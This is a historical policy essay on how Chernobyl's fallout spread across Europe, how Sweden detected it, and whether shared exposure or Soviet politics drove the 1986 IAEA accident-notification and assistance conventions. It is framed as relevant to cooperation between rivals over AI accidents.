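# Chernobyl's fallout as a shared danger between rivals, and whether AI accidents create one

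## How Chernobyl's fallout crossed Europe and was traced

On 26 April 1986, an explosion and fire at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine spread fallout (radioactive material that settles from the air onto land, water and food) over most of Europe. Within five months, the Soviet Union and its Western rivals had adopted two treaties on nuclear accidents. Scholars disagree about whether the shared exposure produced that cooperation. The answer bears on whether accidents with advanced artificial intelligence could give rival states, above all the United States and China, a similar reason to work together.

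In 1986 Europe was divided between two opposing military alliances. The United States led NATO, whose members included Britain, West Germany, Italy and Norway. The Soviet Union led the Warsaw Pact, which also included Poland, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, all under communist governments. Sweden, Finland, Austria and Switzerland belonged to neither. Each superpower kept thousands of nuclear warheads for use against the other.

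Both superpowers nevertheless belonged to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a Vienna-based intergovernmental body founded in 1957. Its main purpose is to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy. By 1986 it was also publishing safety guidance and sending inspectors to check that states did not divert nuclear material to weapons. It also gave engineers from East and West a place to meet. But it could not inspect a reactor's safety without the government's consent, and no worldwide treaty required a government to warn its neighbours of an accident.

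### What failed at the reactor

Chernobyl's fourth reactor was an RBMK, a type the Soviet Union built only on its own territory. Water carried heat out of the core, and graphite blocks slowed the neutrons that keep a chain reaction going. The water also absorbed some neutrons. When it boiled into steam it absorbed fewer, so the reaction sped up, and the extra heat made more steam. The heating of the fuel held this loop in check at normal power but not below about a fifth of full power, according to OECD NEA's *Chernobyl*, an assessment by the nuclear agency of the OECD, a group of mostly Western industrial countries.

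On the night of the accident, the operators planned to test whether a turbine, spinning down after a power cut, could drive the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. Power fell far below the level planned for the test. To raise it, they pulled out most of the control rods, which slow the reaction by absorbing neutrons. This left six to eight rods in use, when standing orders required thirty. Then the flow of cooling water dropped, steam built up, and power surged to roughly a hundred times its rated level. At 01:23 two explosions destroyed the core and the roof above it.

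At an IAEA meeting in Vienna that August, Soviet experts gave an incomplete account that blamed operators for breaking the rules, and the agency's safety advisers found it plausible. Six years later, in *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), the advisers used new Soviet reports to describe a fault in the control rods. Each rod carried a length of graphite below its absorbing part. When a fully withdrawn rod began to fall, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core, so an emergency shutdown could briefly speed up the reaction there. The IAEA (1993) summarised the change as a shift in emphasis from the staff to the design.

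The explosions threw fuel, graphite and gas about a kilometre into the air, and the heaviest pieces fell near the plant. The fire that followed did much to spread the contamination across Europe. Graphite in the open core burned for days, and the hot gas above it kept lifting iodine, caesium and fine fuel dust into the strong winds at higher altitudes. Helicopter crews dropped about 5,000 tonnes of sand, clay, lead and other material to smother the fire. Much of this missed the target, according to the OECD agency, and it may have insulated the core and made it hotter, which would help explain why the release increased again after a week.

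Scientists measure radioactive material in becquerels, where one becquerel is one atomic nucleus decaying per second. This is a tiny amount, so releases from a whole accident are given in petabecquerels (PBq), each a million billion becquerels. Two substances gave the public most of its dose. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, meaning half of any quantity decays in that time, so people receive nearly all of its dose within a few weeks. It falls on grass, passes into cows' milk and collects in the thyroid gland of people who drink it. Caesium-137 has a half-life of about 30 years and spreads through the whole body because it behaves chemically like potassium. Scientists use it to map lasting contamination because it decays slowly and is easy to measure.

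In *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), UNSCEAR, the United Nations committee of radiation scientists, estimated that the reactor released about 1,760 PBq of iodine-131 and 85 PBq of caesium-137. In ten days, it released about nine per cent as much caesium-137 as all atmospheric nuclear weapons tests combined, which released 948 PBq.

### Ten days of changing wind

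The reactor released radioactive material over several days. The OECD NEA estimates that the daily release of iodine-131 fell from 704 PBq on 26 April to 62 PBq on 1 May, then rose to 130 PBq on both 4 and 5 May before dropping suddenly. The wind kept changing direction during this time, so almost every part of Europe was downwind at some point.

The first and largest part of the cloud moved west and north-west across Poland and the Baltic republics and reached Scandinavia on 27 April. Some of it drifted on to the Netherlands, Belgium and Britain. Other material spread that day towards east-central Europe, southern Germany, Italy and Yugoslavia. On the 28th the wind at the plant shifted to the east. Rain that day and the next brought fallout down over the border between Belarus and Russia, some 200 kilometres from the reactor, and around Kaluga, Tula and Orel, about 500 kilometres away. Over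 the following week the plume travelled south to Romania, Bulgaria, the Black Sea and Turkey. Material released around 5 May crossed central Europe and reached Scandinavia again. Swedish instruments recorded a second, lower peak around 9 May, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Monitoring stations found traces as far away as Japan and North America, but none in the southern hemisphere.

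The amount of fallout a place received depended more on whether it was raining when the cloud passed than on the cloud's path. The particles carrying iodine and caesium were less than a thousandth of a millimetre across, small enough to stay in the air for days. In dry weather, only wind and turbulence bring such particles down. Raindrops sweep them out of the air, and deposits in a shower can be ten times higher, according to *Depositions in soil* (2023) by IRSN, the French radiation institute. Hills and mountains also increase deposits because they stir the air and draw more rain.

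The fallout landed unevenly across Europe. Upper Austria, where it rained, received an average of 59,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, about three thousand times Portugal's average of 20. Differences within a single country could be nearly as sharp. Around Gävle, on Sweden's east coast, rain fell on 28 April and the following morning, and outdoor radiation rose about a hundredfold, while some other Swedish stations registered no increase.

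### How much fell, and on whom

Soviet authorities classed land as contaminated if it held more than 37,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per square metre, a threshold that UNSCEAR calls arbitrary. About 150,000 square kilometres of the Soviet Union, home to more than five million people, exceeded that threshold, as did 45,000 square kilometres in other countries.

Estimates differ on where the caesium fell. UNSCEAR estimates that about 40 of the 85 PBq came down on Soviet territory, which leaves slightly more than half for the rest of Europe, the seas and the rest of the hemisphere. *The atlas of cesium-137 contamination of Europe after the Chernobyl accident* (1996), from a joint project of the European Commission and institutes in Russia, Belarus and Ukraine, gives a figure of 80 PBq for Europe as a whole, with 77.5 per cent of that, about 62 PBq, in those three republics. The project used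 data from institutes and authorities in more than thirty countries, according to the European Commission's *Atlas on the caesium deposition across Europe after the Chernobyl accident*.

By the atlas figures, about 18 PBq fell on the rest of Europe. A later report by the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection gives an estimate of about 10 PBq for the Nordic countries, and the atlas shares for Sweden, Finland and Norway add up to nearly 9. The figures for northern Europe therefore agree fairly well, and the disagreement probably lies mostly in the Soviet numbers. Soviet scientists had first estimated the release from what landed inside their own borders, and the caesium figure rose once others counted the fallout elsewhere.

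The table turns the atlas's percentages into amounts and adds each country's alignment in 1986.

| Country | Alignment in 1986 | Share of caesium-137 on Europe | Amount (PBq) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | Soviet Union | 33.5% | 26.8 |
| Russia | Soviet Union | 24% | 19.2 |
| Ukraine | Soviet Union | 20% | 16.0 |
| Sweden | Neutral | 4.4% | 3.5 |
| Finland | Neutral | 4.3% | 3.4 |
| Bulgaria | Warsaw Pact | 2.8% | 2.2 |
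| Austria | Neutral | 2.7% | 2.2 |
| Norway | NATO | 2.3% | 1.8 |
| Romania | Warsaw Pact | 2.0% | 1.6 |
| Germany | Two states, one in each alliance | 1.1% | 0.9 |

These ten countries account for 97 per cent of the total. Even if all of Germany's share had fallen on West Germany and the remaining 3 per cent on NATO members, the alliance would have received little more than six per cent. Neutral Sweden, Finland and Austria together received more than eleven per cent. The United States, the Soviet Union's chief rival, received only traces. Any explanation of the cooperation of 1986 as a response to a danger common to both blocs has to account for how unevenly the fallout was distributed.

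Doses were uneven too. Radiation dose to the body is measured in millisieverts, and people receive about 2.4 a year from natural sources. UNSCEAR estimates that some 500 million people elsewhere in Europe received an average of 0.3 millisieverts from Chernobyl over twenty years. It found no persuasive evidence of illness caused by radiation in the general population, apart from thyroid cancer in the three republics. The accident still disrupted life in Sweden in 1986. Farmers kept cows indoors and ran short of hay, some meat went to waste, the radiation institute took up to 2,000 calls a day, and foreign tourists stayed away.

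The fallout caused transboundary harm, meaning damage in one state from an activity in another, and few governments had planned for it. Sweden's detailed emergency plans covered five of its 24 counties and were meant for accidents at Swedish plants. The OECD NEA concluded that even countries without reactors needed plans for accidents abroad, and that these plans could work only if governments shared information quickly. Two states are mutually vulnerable when each can be harmed by an accident in the other and cannot protect itself alone, even by spending more at home.

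### Forsmark, Monday 28 April

The accident became public after an employee's shoes set off a radiation monitor at a doorway in Forsmark, a nuclear power plant on the Swedish coast north of Stockholm. The Kyiv Post says this happened at half past seven, while *Deadly Meltdown* (Greenwald, 1986), a report for *Time* magazine, says nine o'clock. The chronology in *Accident and immediate consequences*, by the anti-nuclear information network WISE, also begins at nine, but in Chernobyl time, two hours ahead of Sweden's. The alarm therefore more likely went off at seven or half past seven.

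The staff first suspected their own plant. They checked all three reactor blocks within about an hour and found them clean, based on converted times from the same chronology, as reproduced by Laka, a Dutch anti-nuclear archive. Measurements at the chimneys were also normal. But the ground outside was radioactive, and people were carrying the material in on their soles. Managers could not explain it, so as a precaution they declared an alert and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away.

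At around ten o'clock the news reached the radiation protection institute in Stockholm, whose emergency group met half an hour later. Shortly afterwards the Studsvik research centre, some 200 kilometres down the coast, also reported abnormal readings. Sweden's other nuclear plants did the same in the afternoon, and laboratories in Finland and Denmark confirmed that they were seeing them too. These reports made a leak at Forsmark look less and less likely.

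At 12:15 the emergency group called the National Defence Research Institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air filters. Its scientists immediately analysed a sample just taken in Stockholm. In about 45 minutes they concluded from the proportions of different radioactive substances that a reactor had failed somewhere. Reactors and bombs leave different mixtures. Caesium-134, for example, builds up slowly in fuel that has spent months in a reactor, while a nuclear explosion makes hardly any. On a Stockholm filter that ran from 28 to 30 April, caesium-134 was about half as active as caesium-137.

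Every morning, Sweden's weather service calculated the route that air arriving over the country had taken and automatically sent the result to the defence institute. That morning's air had come from Latvia, Lithuania, Belarus and Ukraine, which ruled out every Swedish reactor and left several Soviet plants as candidates: Ignalina, Rovno, Chernobyl, Kursk and Novovoronezh. The radiation institute had this list by about 13:00, within three hours of the first call to Stockholm. Jensen and Lindhe, two of the institute's staff, wrote in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on Ignalina in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden than Chernobyl is.

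That afternoon air force jets collected samples along the eastern border, partly to rule out the remote chance that a satellite carrying a reactor had fallen from orbit. In the evening a naval helicopter flew into the cloud and found it between 200 and 1,000 metres above the sea. The geological survey later mapped the fallout by scanning the whole country from aircraft at a height of 150 metres, as SGU's *Airborne gamma radiation measurements after the Chernobyl accident* recounts.

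Sweden could trace the fallout with equipment it had built because of the nuclear arms race. The defence institute had set up its filter network to check compliance with nuclear test bans, and the 25 ground stations that measured radiation around the clock dated from the weapons tests of around 1960. Some ground stations had shown a rise on 27 April, but the institute did not start collecting their readings systematically until the 28th, after shoes set off a radiation alarm at a power plant.

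Chernobyl thus had high visibility, meaning that outsiders could detect that something had happened without help from those responsible. Attribution, or establishing who or what caused a harm with enough confidence to act on it, was almost as easy. The substances showed that a reactor had failed, weather records showed where the air had been, and one state owned all the candidate reactors.

### What Moscow told others

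Swedish diplomats asked Moscow what had happened but got no explanation. *They didn't want to believe that the irreparable had happened* reports that the Soviet government disclosed the accident only after Sweden threatened to submit an official request to the IAEA. Whether or not the threat prompted it, the state news agency TASS issued a brief notice on 28 April, more than two and a half days after the explosion, and the main evening television news repeated it. Documents from the Politburo, the Soviet Communist Party's ruling committee, in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) show a shift from cover-up to disclosure. Disclosure remained limited, and on 10 May the Politburo turned down a request from Sweden's energy minister to visit and exchange information on nuclear safety.

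Moscow left its ally Poland as uninformed as its rivals. In the early hours of 28 April, a monitoring station at Mikołajki in north-eastern Poland recorded a 700-fold rise in the radioactivity of the air. The Polish scientist Jaworowski wrote in *Las cuatro primeras semanas* that staff there immediately telephoned the central radiation laboratory in Warsaw. Polish experts therefore knew that something was wrong before Forsmark's alarm went off, but not what it was. One leading expert learned of the accident from BBC radio late that afternoon, according to Przystanek Historia's *Katastrofa w elektrowni jądrowej w Czarnobylu*, and Poland's communist leaders had heard nothing from Moscow either. The Polish state news agency passed on the TASS bulletins, and most Poles found out from Western stations, according to Polskie Radio's *How Poland's state news agency soft-pedaled Chernobyl disaster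 under communist rule* (2026).

The Polish government was then quicker to act than to inform the public. Scientists urged it to distribute ordinary, non-radioactive iodine. The thyroid absorbs iodine quickly and stores it for a long time, so a gland that is already full takes up less of the radioactive kind. The dose works best when taken early. On Tuesday 29 April a crisis group in Warsaw decided to give an iodine solution to children up to the age of 16. The Spectator (1986) reported that ambulances were already driving into remote villages in the north-east that night.

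Poland's state pharmacy organisation held enough potassium iodide for about 90 million doses, according to Nauman and Wolff's *Iodide prophylaxis for reactor accidents*. All 3,348 Polish pharmacies mixed and handed out the iodide solution, with help from hospitals, schools and nurseries. About 10 million children and young people received it, or 98 per cent of those up to 16, according to an account the IAEA published. Several million adults also took it, against official advice.

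Polish officials told their public more than other Soviet bloc governments did, but still understated the danger, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Radiation Danger Was Worse Than Poland Admitted*. In the Soviet Union, advice about milk came late or not at all, particularly to private farmers, and many children drank it fresh. By 2006 doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers among people in Belarus, Ukraine and the affected parts of Russia who had been under 18 at the time of the accident. Fifteen of these cancers had been fatal by 2005. UNSCEAR attributes a substantial fraction of the cancers to radioactive iodine. It judges that thyroid doses still received were negligible in Poland and other European countries that promptly restricted milk or other food or gave out protective iodine.

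### Caesium in the food chain

Most Swedish farming recovered within weeks. Iodine decayed, new grass diluted the caesium, and on 25 June 1986 the authorities let cows graze freely throughout the country. Reindeer herding, the main livelihood of the Sami, an indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, was affected for longer in the most contaminated counties. Reindeer live largely on lichen, which absorbs caesium so readily that scientists had noticed unusual levels in the animals after the weapons tests of the 1960s. Many reindeer slaughtered in the worst-affected districts in 1986 carried more than 10,000 becquerels of caesium-137 per kilogram, while Sweden's limit for food was 300.

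That summer, the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection warned that caesium levels there might stay above the limit for years without special measures. Caesium leaves forests and other uncultivated land far more slowly than it leaves farmland. More than twenty years after the accident, UNSCEAR still found the highest levels in reindeer, game, mushrooms and berries.

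## The view that shared exposure produced the 1986 agreements

The argument from shared exposure is that a government could do little alone about fallout from abroad. The fallout landed in countries that had no control over the reactor and could not have kept it out, and people there learned of it within days. Their governments could limit the harm by handing out iodine or restricting milk, but only if they knew early what was coming, and the country with the damaged reactor knew most about that. Any country with reactors might one day need such a warning or owe one, so on this view common rules for civil nuclear safety became worth having even between rivals.

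Hans Blix, a former Swedish foreign minister who headed the IAEA, made much the same argument to the agency's member states on 24 September 1986. According to the IAEA's *Record of the First Plenary Meeting* (1987), he compared reactors with ships and aircraft. Ships share sea lanes and aircraft share the air, so states had long accepted binding safety rules for both. A reactor stays on one state's territory, and states had made few binding commitments on reactor safety. They had cooperated mainly because they gained from each other's experience. Blix said this changed when governments realised that an accident could have consequences very far away, which gave them a strong interest in high safety standards everywhere.

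Speakers from both alliances gave similar reasons. US President Ronald Reagan wrote in a message to the meeting that Chernobyl demonstrated the "profoundly interdependent nature of our world". West Germany's delegate said that no country could solve the problem alone. Hungary's delegate regretted that it had taken a major accident to bring governments to a consensus, according to the IAEA record of a later session. Diplomats tend to stress common interests at conferences, so these statements are weak evidence of motive. They are stronger evidence when considered with the speed of the negotiations and the range of states that took part.

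### Exposure and the cost of acting

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguished two ways events abroad can hurt a country. A country is sensitive if it suffers costs before it has had time to change its policies, and vulnerable if it still suffers them after doing what it can. For example, a country that imports oil is sensitive to a rise in oil prices, but not very vulnerable if it can switch cheaply to its own coal.

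Countries under the Chernobyl cloud could reduce some of the harm but not all of it. Poland reduced the harm to its children with iodine, and Sweden kept its cows indoors, but neither could remove the caesium from its forests. Early warning reduced countries' vulnerability by giving governments more time to act.

The economic losses spread further than the illness. *The Chernobyl Accident: A Case Study in International Law* (Malone, 1987) collects claims from the first months. Italian farmers said in May that they were losing 3.3 million dollars a day, and the West German government thought its damages might run into billions. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, banned fresh food from Eastern Europe. The ban cost Poland, a Soviet ally, a million dollars in May alone.

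Governments had little hope of recovering these losses. In 1941, after fumes from a Canadian smelter damaged forests in the United States, a tribunal held that a state may not let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another. But Canada had agreed to arbitration by treaty. Malone concluded that the Soviet Union was responsible under international law for Chernobyl's damage, but that enforcing a claim was virtually impossible. Some governments also had reasons not to try. Britain considered seeking compensation but hesitated because Scandinavian countries might then demand payment for acid rain caused by British pollution.

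Exposure is only one of the things that determine what a government will support. In *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994) also considered abatement costs, meaning what a country would have to spend to carry out the policy. They expected "pushers", which are badly exposed and have low costs, to support strict rules most strongly, and "draggers", which have little exposure and high costs, to resist them. Countries with both high exposure and high costs are "intermediates", and those with neither are "bystanders".

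Austria fits the description of a pusher. Its voters had rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum, so it had no working reactors to improve, yet it received some of the heaviest fallout outside the Soviet Union. At the September meeting, its foreign minister called for binding safety standards that IAEA specialists could verify and for neighbouring states to have a say in the planning of new plants. The Soviet Union was an intermediate, with the heaviest fallout of all and reactors that would be expensive to fix. Judged by fallout alone, the United States was a bystander, since it received only traces. Its delegate said that the duty to report accidents would require no change in American policy.

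The theory also helps explain why some of the 1986 proposals succeeded and others failed. Reporting accidents was a small burden for governments, while binding safety standards could have forced some of them to rebuild or close reactors. West Germany also wanted such standards, along with regular visits by IAEA safety teams. Britain argued that an international inspectorate was impossible because reactors and languages differed and inspectors needed to be close to the plants. The 1986 conventions required governments to report accidents and set out procedures for giving help, but they contained no safety standards.

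The theory warrants caution. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta developed it for ozone depletion and acid rain, and *National Self-interest* (2002) reported that its predictions largely held for ozone, but that for acid rain it explained only the pushers well. When another researcher applied it to climate policy, 11 of 24 countries behaved as predicted. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also accepted that governments respond to the risk they perceive. West Germany changed its policy on acid rain in the early 1980s, after Germans learned how badly their own forests had suffered. After Chernobyl, governments learned of their exposure much faster, because instruments detected the cloud within days.

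### From Tokyo to Vienna, May to September 1986

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, met in Tokyo just over a week after the explosion. The Los Angeles Times' *3 Nations Vow to Raise Nuclear Issue in Tokyo* (1986) reported that Japan, West Germany and Italy wanted nuclear safety to be a major topic, while the US secretary of state, George Shultz, did not want it to dominate. Fallout could explain why West Germany and Italy wanted this, but hardly why Japan did. Diplomatic records that Japan later declassified show that it was trying to protect nuclear power (The Japan Times, 2017). References to "radiation" and "concerns" disappeared from the draft statement.

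In their statement of 5 May, the leaders declared that every country was responsible for giving prompt and detailed information about nuclear accidents, particularly those that might affect other countries (Reagan Library, 1986). They said that the Soviet Union had not done so and urged it to start. They also called for an international convention on reporting accidents "with the least possible delay", building on the IAEA's existing voluntary guidelines.

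By then Moscow had begun to cooperate with the agency. A week after the accident, the Soviet government invited Blix and two nuclear experts to visit. They received briefings, went to Kiev and saw the damaged plant from the air. Soviet officials said they were ready to provide information for a joint analysis of the accident.

The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, first spoke publicly about Chernobyl on 14 May, in a televised address (Gorbachev, 1986, *Выступление М.С.Горбачева по советскому телевидению*). He accused the United States and its allies of using the disaster for an anti-Soviet campaign, and said the G7 leaders had seized on it to distract attention from the arms race. He also proposed an international system for the safe development of nuclear power, with prompt notification of accidents and a way for states to help each other quickly. He called for a special conference in Vienna,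 a stronger IAEA and a larger role for other United Nations bodies.

The White House replied the same day. It objected to what it called unfounded charges but said the safety proposals deserved "the most serious consideration" (text in the Reagan Library). Gorbachev then explained his ideas more fully in a letter to Blix (Gorbachev 1986, *Letter from Mr. M. Gorbachev*). Some states wanted the IAEA to set up a provisional reporting system in June, before any convention existed, and he saw no reason to wait. He also sent much the same proposals to the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher. Each side had thus publicly endorsed a reporting convention while still attacking the other. Exposure to a common danger may well have brought their positions together, although Gorbachev also had his own political reasons.

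On 21 May the IAEA's Board of Governors, a smaller body of member states, decided to convene government experts to draft two treaties. The experts met in Vienna from 21 July to 15 August, according to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986). They came from 62 countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and both German states. A Dutch ambassador chaired the talks, with vice-chairmen from Egypt, Brazil and East Germany. Some experts recorded reservations about particular provisions, but the group adopted both texts by consensus.

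Ten days later, more than 500 nuclear specialists gathered in Vienna to hear the Soviet account of the accident. The account was incomplete, but it impressed many governments. Blix called it "very frank", and Britain's delegate praised the Soviet Union for supplying the facts rather than concealing them out of national pride. The American delegate was more critical, telling the September meeting that it would have been unnecessary "if one country had not failed to meet its international responsibilities".

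He nevertheless announced that the United States would sign both conventions. The member states adopted them on 26 September, five months after the explosion. There was no formal vote, and Blix knew of no member government that opposed them, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that the reporting treaty entered into force on 27 October. It took effect that quickly because it needed the consent of only three states. The treaty on assistance took effect in 1987.

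### What the conventions require

The Early Notification Convention obliges states to report nuclear accidents that may affect other states. Article 1 sets three conditions (*1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, 1986, reproduced by the Centre for International Law). The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste site or the transport of nuclear fuel. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be able to cross one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State".

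The convention gives no figure for what counts as significant, so the state where the accident happened makes the first judgement. Several countries tried to make governments report smaller accidents too, but the conference turned them down, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Once an accident meets the conditions, the state must "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the countries that the release may reach. It can contact those countries directly or through the agency. The notice covers what happened, when and where. The state must then promptly supply whatever it knows about:

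- the cause of the accident and how it is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather and water conditions that will carry the material
- radiation measurements and the protective steps it has taken or planned outside the site

In April 1986, Swedish and Polish scientists had to work out much of this for themselves. Under the convention, Moscow would have had to tell both countries as soon as it knew the cloud might reach them.

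Each member state must also name a contact point that is available at all hours, and the IAEA keeps the list. A country without nuclear activities cannot count on a warning from a nuclear neighbour that has not joined the convention. It can ask the IAEA to study how it might set up its own radiation monitoring, but the provision offers only the study.

The convention is weaker on enforcement and sets no penalty for failing to report an accident. States can take disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state may exempt itself from both when it joins. Any member can leave with a year's notice. A government that breaks the rules therefore mainly risks its reputation, and that risk is greater if other countries can detect the release.

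The second treaty, the Assistance Convention, allows a state to ask other members or the IAEA for help in a radiation emergency, even if the accident happened in another country. Members must promptly say whether they can help and on what terms, but they may refuse. They also tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could make available. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the requesting state directs the work on its own territory, which matters to a government that fears foreign teams might use an emergency to gather information.

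### Separating reactors from weapons

Rivals could agree on these rules more easily because they treated reactor safety separately from nuclear arms. This was a case of desecuritization, which means no longer treating an issue as a matter of threat and defence and instead handling it as an ordinary technical or political one. The separation was partly a choice, because no clear technical line divided the civil nuclear industry from the military one. As Malone noted, graphite reactors like Chernobyl's can be useful for making weapons-grade plutonium.

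Gorbachev repeatedly linked the accident to nuclear weapons. In his May speech he extended a Soviet halt to nuclear testing until 6 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and offered to meet Reagan immediately, perhaps in Hiroshima, to agree on a test ban. The Soviet Union's written proposals to the September meeting began with the bombing of Japan (IAEA, *Programme for Establishing an International Regime for the Safe Development of Nuclear Energy*, 1986). The Soviet delegate told the meeting that genuine nuclear safety was inconceivable without an end to preparations for nuclear war.

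The Soviet Union nevertheless accepted the conventions without a test ban. Government experts drafted the texts at the IAEA rather than in arms control talks, and they did not have to settle how many warheads each side should hold or who had started the arms race.

The convention covers some military accidents. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", and Blix told the member states that accidents at military installations were to be reported too. He pointed out that a neighbouring country would not care whether the radiation came from a civilian or a military reactor. However, the convention's list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Several countries wanted governments to disclose weapons accidents, but the conference rejected this as well. Under a separate article, states may choose to report accidents outside the list.

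Some governments volunteered to report more than the treaty required. The United States promised to report any other nuclear accident that might have radiological effects across a border. Indonesia, which had wanted a broader treaty, welcomed assurances from certain countries that they would report all nuclear accidents, according to the IAEA record of its speech. Making the reporting of weapons accidents voluntary left a gap, since fallout from a damaged warhead could also cross a border, but it let nuclear powers join without a legal duty to reveal problems with their arsenals.

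### American and Soviet regulators

The United States and the Soviet Union also pursued their own agreement. They had exchanged information on reactor safety until Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in 1979, according to *Melting Ice with the Peaceful Atom*, an account by the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Discussions resumed after Reagan and Gorbachev met in 1985. Chernobyl therefore cannot explain why the talks resumed, though it made the subject more urgent.

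In August 1986, a joint US-Soviet committee on peaceful nuclear energy met for the first time in eight years. It agreed to exchange technical delegations to prepare for possible work on power plant safety. After meeting American experts, the Soviet official Andronik Petrosyants said he hoped they had "broken the ice of mistrust".

Much mistrust remained. In March 1987, an American team toured Soviet nuclear sites, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. It reported that Soviet experts had little enthusiasm for formal cooperation and had agreed only to more talks. In Washington, some officials suspected a trap. Carol Kessler, who worked for the regulator and the State Department, recalled strong opposition from military representatives. At one meeting between agencies, an officer stood on a chair and told the others they were ruining their grandchildren's lives by negotiating with the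 Soviets.

Such objections reflect a concern with relative gains, which are advantages that matter to a state because its rival does not have them. Even if both countries made their reactors safer, an official might worry that the Soviet Union would learn more from the exchange or use it to appear trustworthy. The shared danger did not remove that worry, but in December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev called for an agreement on reactor safety. The two governments signed one on the second anniversary of Chernobyl, setting up ten working groups on subjects such as regulation, plant operations and radiation protection. The United States soon made similar agreements with other Soviet bloc countries.

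In 1987 the Soviet reactor experts were not the most eager to cooperate, and the talks gained momentum with the support of the two leaders. If the danger alone had been driving cooperation, one would expect reactor experts to have been the most eager.

### Who pays for a safer reactor

Sharing information is cheap, but making a reactor safer can be expensive. An invented example shows when a neighbouring country's exposure could lead it to help pay. Suppose a 1.2-billion-dollar upgrade to one reactor lowers the chance of a 200-billion-dollar disaster by one percentage point over the life of the plant. That cuts the expected damage (the cost of the disaster multiplied by its probability) by 2 billion dollars. Half of this damage would fall on the owner's country and half on the neighbour.

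The owner would spend 1.2 billion to save itself 1 billion, so it will not pay for the upgrade alone. But the upgrade would also save the neighbour 1 billion, so the two countries together would gain 0.8 billion. Both come out ahead if the neighbour contributes more than 0.2 billion and less than 1 billion. A contribution of 0.6 billion would leave each 0.4 billion better off.

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta describe such side payments as a way to change another state's position on environmental protection. Finland, for example, was willing to pay for pollution control in neighbouring parts of Russia because the pollution harmed Finland. They argue that payments work best when they are small for the country paying and large for the country receiving them.

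A deal is harder to reach with several neighbours. If the foreign damage fell equally on ten countries, each would save only 0.1 billion from the upgrade. None would cover the owner's 0.2 billion shortfall alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. Payments can also lead an owner to delay work it would otherwise have done, in the hope that someone else will fund it.

A duty to compensate other countries would achieve the same result without a contribution from the neighbour. The owner would then count the full 2 billion of expected damage and would gain by paying for the upgrade itself. West Germany proposed this polluter-pays principle at the September meeting. Neither convention requires a state to pay for the damage its accident causes abroad.

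In this example, the neighbour is exposed to the owner's reactor but poses no danger to the owner. Austria was in the neighbour's position relative to the Soviet Union. Exposure becomes mutual when each country has a reactor that could contaminate the other. Suppose two countries, A and B, each face the choice described above, with the same costs and damage. The table shows what each would gain or lose, in billions of dollars.

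| Who upgrades | Result for A | Result for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only A | −0.2 | +1.0 |
| Only B | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| Both | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Both countries do better if both upgrade than if neither does, and neither has to pay the other. But each would do better still by letting the other upgrade and saving its own money. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual exposure gives both a reason to make a deal, but each also needs a way to check that the other has upgraded. That helps explain why Austria and West Germany wanted international experts to visit plants.

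Several European countries were physically exposed to each other's reactor accidents. Sweden, West Germany and the Soviet Union all ran reactors, and Chernobyl had shown how far fallout could travel. The two superpowers were much less exposed to each other, but fallout had reached American allies, and both superpowers depended on public acceptance of nuclear power. Blix told the September meeting that an accident anywhere might affect attitudes to nuclear power everywhere. In his message, Reagan described cooperation on safety as essential to the industry's growth, and Gorbachev had said in May that it was hard to imagine the future world economy without nuclear energy. An accident in either country could therefore damage the other's nuclear programme even if no fallout landed there, as long as the public learned of it.

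## The view that Soviet politics, money and existing ties did more

Soviet policy was already changing when the Chernobyl cloud crossed Europe. Mikhail Gorbachev had led the country for 13 months and wanted economic reform and arms control, and Soviet nuclear scientists had dealt with Western colleagues for decades. A rival explanation is that these circumstances were mainly responsible for the agreements of 1986. Its supporters can also point out that most of the expensive work on Soviet-designed reactors came after the Soviet Union collapsed, with Western money and under Western pressure, and that governments still behaved as rivals when cooperation would have required them to give something up.

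### Gorbachev's reasons for openness

Gorbachev already wanted arms control before the accident. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, the historian Zubok traces this to Gorbachev's plans for reform at home. Gorbachev's circle believed that trying to match American nuclear weapons had held back the civilian economy, so reform meant stopping the arms race. In January 1986 he announced a plan to abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. In February, two months before the explosion, he told a Communist Party congress that countries in the nuclear age depended on one another. Reagan later drew much the same lesson from Chernobyl.

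Zubok does think the accident mattered. Until April, Gorbachev had wavered between his wish to abolish nuclear weapons and his fear of Reagan's planned missile defence. Afterwards he pressed for a breakthrough. At talks in Stockholm that year, Soviet negotiators accepted on-site inspections of conventional forces for the first time, and in October he met Reagan at Reykjavik. He also used the accident to attack the heroic image of Soviet nuclear power, which had helped to justify the arms build-up. In *Gorbachev and the Chernobyl Disaster*, Zubok writes that Gorbachev also used the crisis to press for domestic reform, arguing that the country had lived beyond its means for fifteen years.

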